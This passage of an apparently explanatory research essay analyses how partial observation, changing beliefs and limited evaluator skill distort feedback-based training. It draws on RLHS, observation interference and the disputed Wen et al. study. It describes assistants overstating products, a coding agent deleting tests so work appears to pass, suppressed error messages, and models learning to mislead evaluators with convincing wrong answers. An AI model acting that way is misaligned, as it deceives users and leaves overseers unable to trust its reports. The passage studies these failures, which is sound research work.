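because this is the most that the unseen steps can contribute. For γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the limit is 9 without any further steps, 1.1 with 20 steps and 0.05 with 50. For γ = 0.99, it takes 687 steps to bring the limit below 0.1. If the evaluator guesses the rest instead of ignoring it, the error can be twice as large.

Waiting for real consequences can be slow or harmful, so the method simulates them. After a conversation with a shopping assistant, for example, a language model predicts what the customer buys and whether the product has the features they need. The evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback. The prediction can be wrong, but it does not depend on how the assistant described the product, so the assistant gains nothing by overstating what the product offers.

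In the main experiments, a language model also played the evaluator. The researchers scored each purchase as −1 if the product lacked a required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback | Satisfaction | True score |
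|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained with either immediate or hindsight feedback. Right after the conversation, people rated the immediate-feedback version 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight version 3.69. Once they learned whether the product met their needs, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The true scores were −0.16 and 0.43, so users of the immediate-feedback version would have done better on average to buy nothing. Judging by whether buyers kept or returned the product, 64% of decisions were regretted with the immediate-feedback version and 23% with the hindsight version.

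This is direct evidence that people's ratings right after a conversation can fail to distinguish a harmful assistant from a helpful one. It is weaker evidence for training on human hindsight, because the training feedback came from a language model. The theorem is also limited because it assumes that the evaluator judges the visible consequences correctly. If a coding agent deletes tests and nobody notices for a year, an evaluator will not discover the problem by reading 50 more steps of the usual log.

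### What if the evaluator's beliefs change?

The theorems about partial observation use a single belief matrix B for all the feedback, but people learn while they give feedback. An evaluator who has caught a coding agent deleting tests will be more suspicious of its next report.

Suppose a fixed bug is worth x = 10 and deleted tests are worth y = −5. At first the evaluator gives a passing report a 95% chance of being a real fix and rates it 9.25. Later they give it only an 80% chance and rate it 7. A learner that knows x but misses the change would infer from the later rating that

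y = (7 − 0.95 · 10)/0.05 = −50

which is ten times the true loss.

If the learner knows about the change, however, the change is useful. Either rating alone leaves x and y ambiguous, but together they give two equations:

0.95x + 0.05y = 9.25 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 7

The only solution is x = 10 and y = −5. In general, feedback given under two known belief matrices leaves an ambiguity only if each matrix would leave it on its own. So evaluators whose beliefs change can reveal more than those whose beliefs are fixed, but only if the learner can track the changes.

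### What if the system influences what people see?

A system that suppresses error messages influences what people see, but the belief matrix can represent this because a failure with a hidden error message and a failure with a visible one are different runs. A system whose choice of what to show carries a message is harder to represent.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study observation interference in a theoretical model. A person and an assistant want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is, and each sees only part of the world. The assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but tell the person more.

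A perfectly aligned assistant may sometimes interfere, but in simple cases it has no need to. Suppose the assistant installs CUDA with a 50% chance of success, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. With a log, they run it only if the installation succeeded, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees nothing that the person doesn't, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves no interference.

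This changes if the assistant has information of its own. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If it cannot send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. This hides information but leads the person to a version that works. An assistant may also have reason to hide information to learn what the person wants. If the person faces a choice that would reveal little about their preferences, the assistant can hide information so that it looks like a choice that would reveal more.

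Human error can also make it better to hide information. Suppose a command has two possible flags, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, while the other is worth 0. From a short summary, the person learns only which flag is better, so they expect it to be worth 4. From a full manual, they learn its exact value. If the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the average value is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual does worse because the person makes more mistakes when they know that little is at stake, and these mistakes lose more value than their extra care gains when the stakes are higher. A developer therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour just by penalising every action that hides information, because the penalty may rule out the best policies.

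When an assistant can filter what it shows, the meaning of an observation depends on its policy. A list of three versions means that three are available if the assistant shows everything, but that three are compatible if it filters out incompatible ones. Even if people know the policy and interpret what they see correctly, a matrix B that was right for the first round of feedback may be wrong after training changes the policy. The first-round feedback is still valid evidence about the return as long as the learner interprets it using the beliefs people had at the time.

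If people base later decisions on what the assistant shows them, their reactions are part of the environment. A policy's true value then depends on their beliefs, even after the learner has found the correct return.

### Evaluators with limited time or skill

An evaluator who could see everything may still lack the time or skill to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this during training. A model either answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, or wrote programs. Both tasks had known correct answers.

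They trained models with about 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. New evaluators then judged the model's answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong, and how often they accepted an incorrect answer on problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

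| Task | Wrong judgements, before and after | Incorrect answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

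Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, they add that they do not doubt the general point that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The figures are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary training misleads people. They also come from small models several generations old, as do the figures in *RLHS*.

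The experiment still illustrates how poor data coverage can affect measurements of belief. Using answers from before training, a developer may accurately measure the gap between evaluators' beliefs and the learner's model of those beliefs. But training can lead to kinds of answers that evaluators are much worse at judging, so the developer has to repeat the measurement during training, on the new policy's output.

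### Can anyone measure what evaluators believe?

The belief matrix for a language model is far too large to write down, so a developer would have to measure beliefs about a few features instead, such as whether a program is correct.

Asking people how confident they are is not enough, because their answers depend on how they are paid. Wen and colleagues asked for confidence levels but warn against treating them as probabilities. In the programming task, a judgement made with 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. One made with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and one made with 50% earned $2 either way. Someone who thinks their judgement is right with probability p expects to earn 1 + 8p dollars by claiming certainty and 2 + 2p by claiming 75%. Claiming certainty earns more whenever p is above 1/6, so a person who wanted to maximise their earnings would always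 do so.

A better payment rule makes honesty the best strategy. For example, people could start with $10 and lose $10 times the squared difference between the probability they report and the truth, which is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't. Someone who believes a program is correct with probability 0.7 then expects $7.90 if they report 0.7, but only $7 if they claim certainty. This rule requires programs whose correctness the developer can check.

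Even when people answer honestly, reaching the accuracy that the guarantees require takes many reports. In the earlier example with children's stories, the guarantee required each feature to be accurate to within about 1.7 percentage points. If honest reports vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, it takes about 860 reports to estimate the average belief about one feature of one story this accurately, with 95% confidence. An individual evaluator's belief may still be far from that average.

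The learner cannot reliably infer both a person's beliefs and the return from the same choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about learning a person's reward and their way of acting on it from the same behaviour. If the learner prefers the simplest joint explanation, some useless solutions will always fit well. For instance, a person who pursues a reward R behaves just like one who does everything possible to minimise −R. Comparisons have the same problem. In the earlier example of an evaluator of unknown reliability, the same ratings fitted different levels of trust in the reports, and the learner could not determine the returns until the evaluator inspected a run in full.

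### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Results that need it | Evidence about its failure | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices follow the Boltzmann formula | All results that recover ratings from choices, including the finite-sample bounds | Hong and colleagues: simulations and 10 people, demonstrations only | Degrades gradually for small differences in return; large differences may be unrecoverable |
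| People ignore what happens after a clip ends | Standard training on parts of runs | Marklund and colleagues: theory; *RLHS*: 200 people | Can remove it, unless the learner also infers expectations or evaluators see the consequences |
| Beliefs stay the same while people give feedback | Ambiguity and robustness theorems with a single B | Worked example only | Degrades gradually if the change is small and the ambiguity is zero; a known change can help |
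| An observation means the same under every policy | Reuse of one B for feedback on later policies | Emmons and colleagues: theory | Can remove it for later feedback, but not for earlier feedback |
| Belief errors are no larger on the trained policy's runs | Any bound that relies on belief errors measured before training | Wen and colleagues: human evaluators, but disputed | Removes it if training leads to runs that evaluators misjudge more |
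| Someone can specify the evaluator's beliefs | Belief-aware training | Confidence reports from Wen and colleagues, which do not reveal beliefs | Degrades gradually if the ambiguity is zero and the error is small; otherwise removes it |
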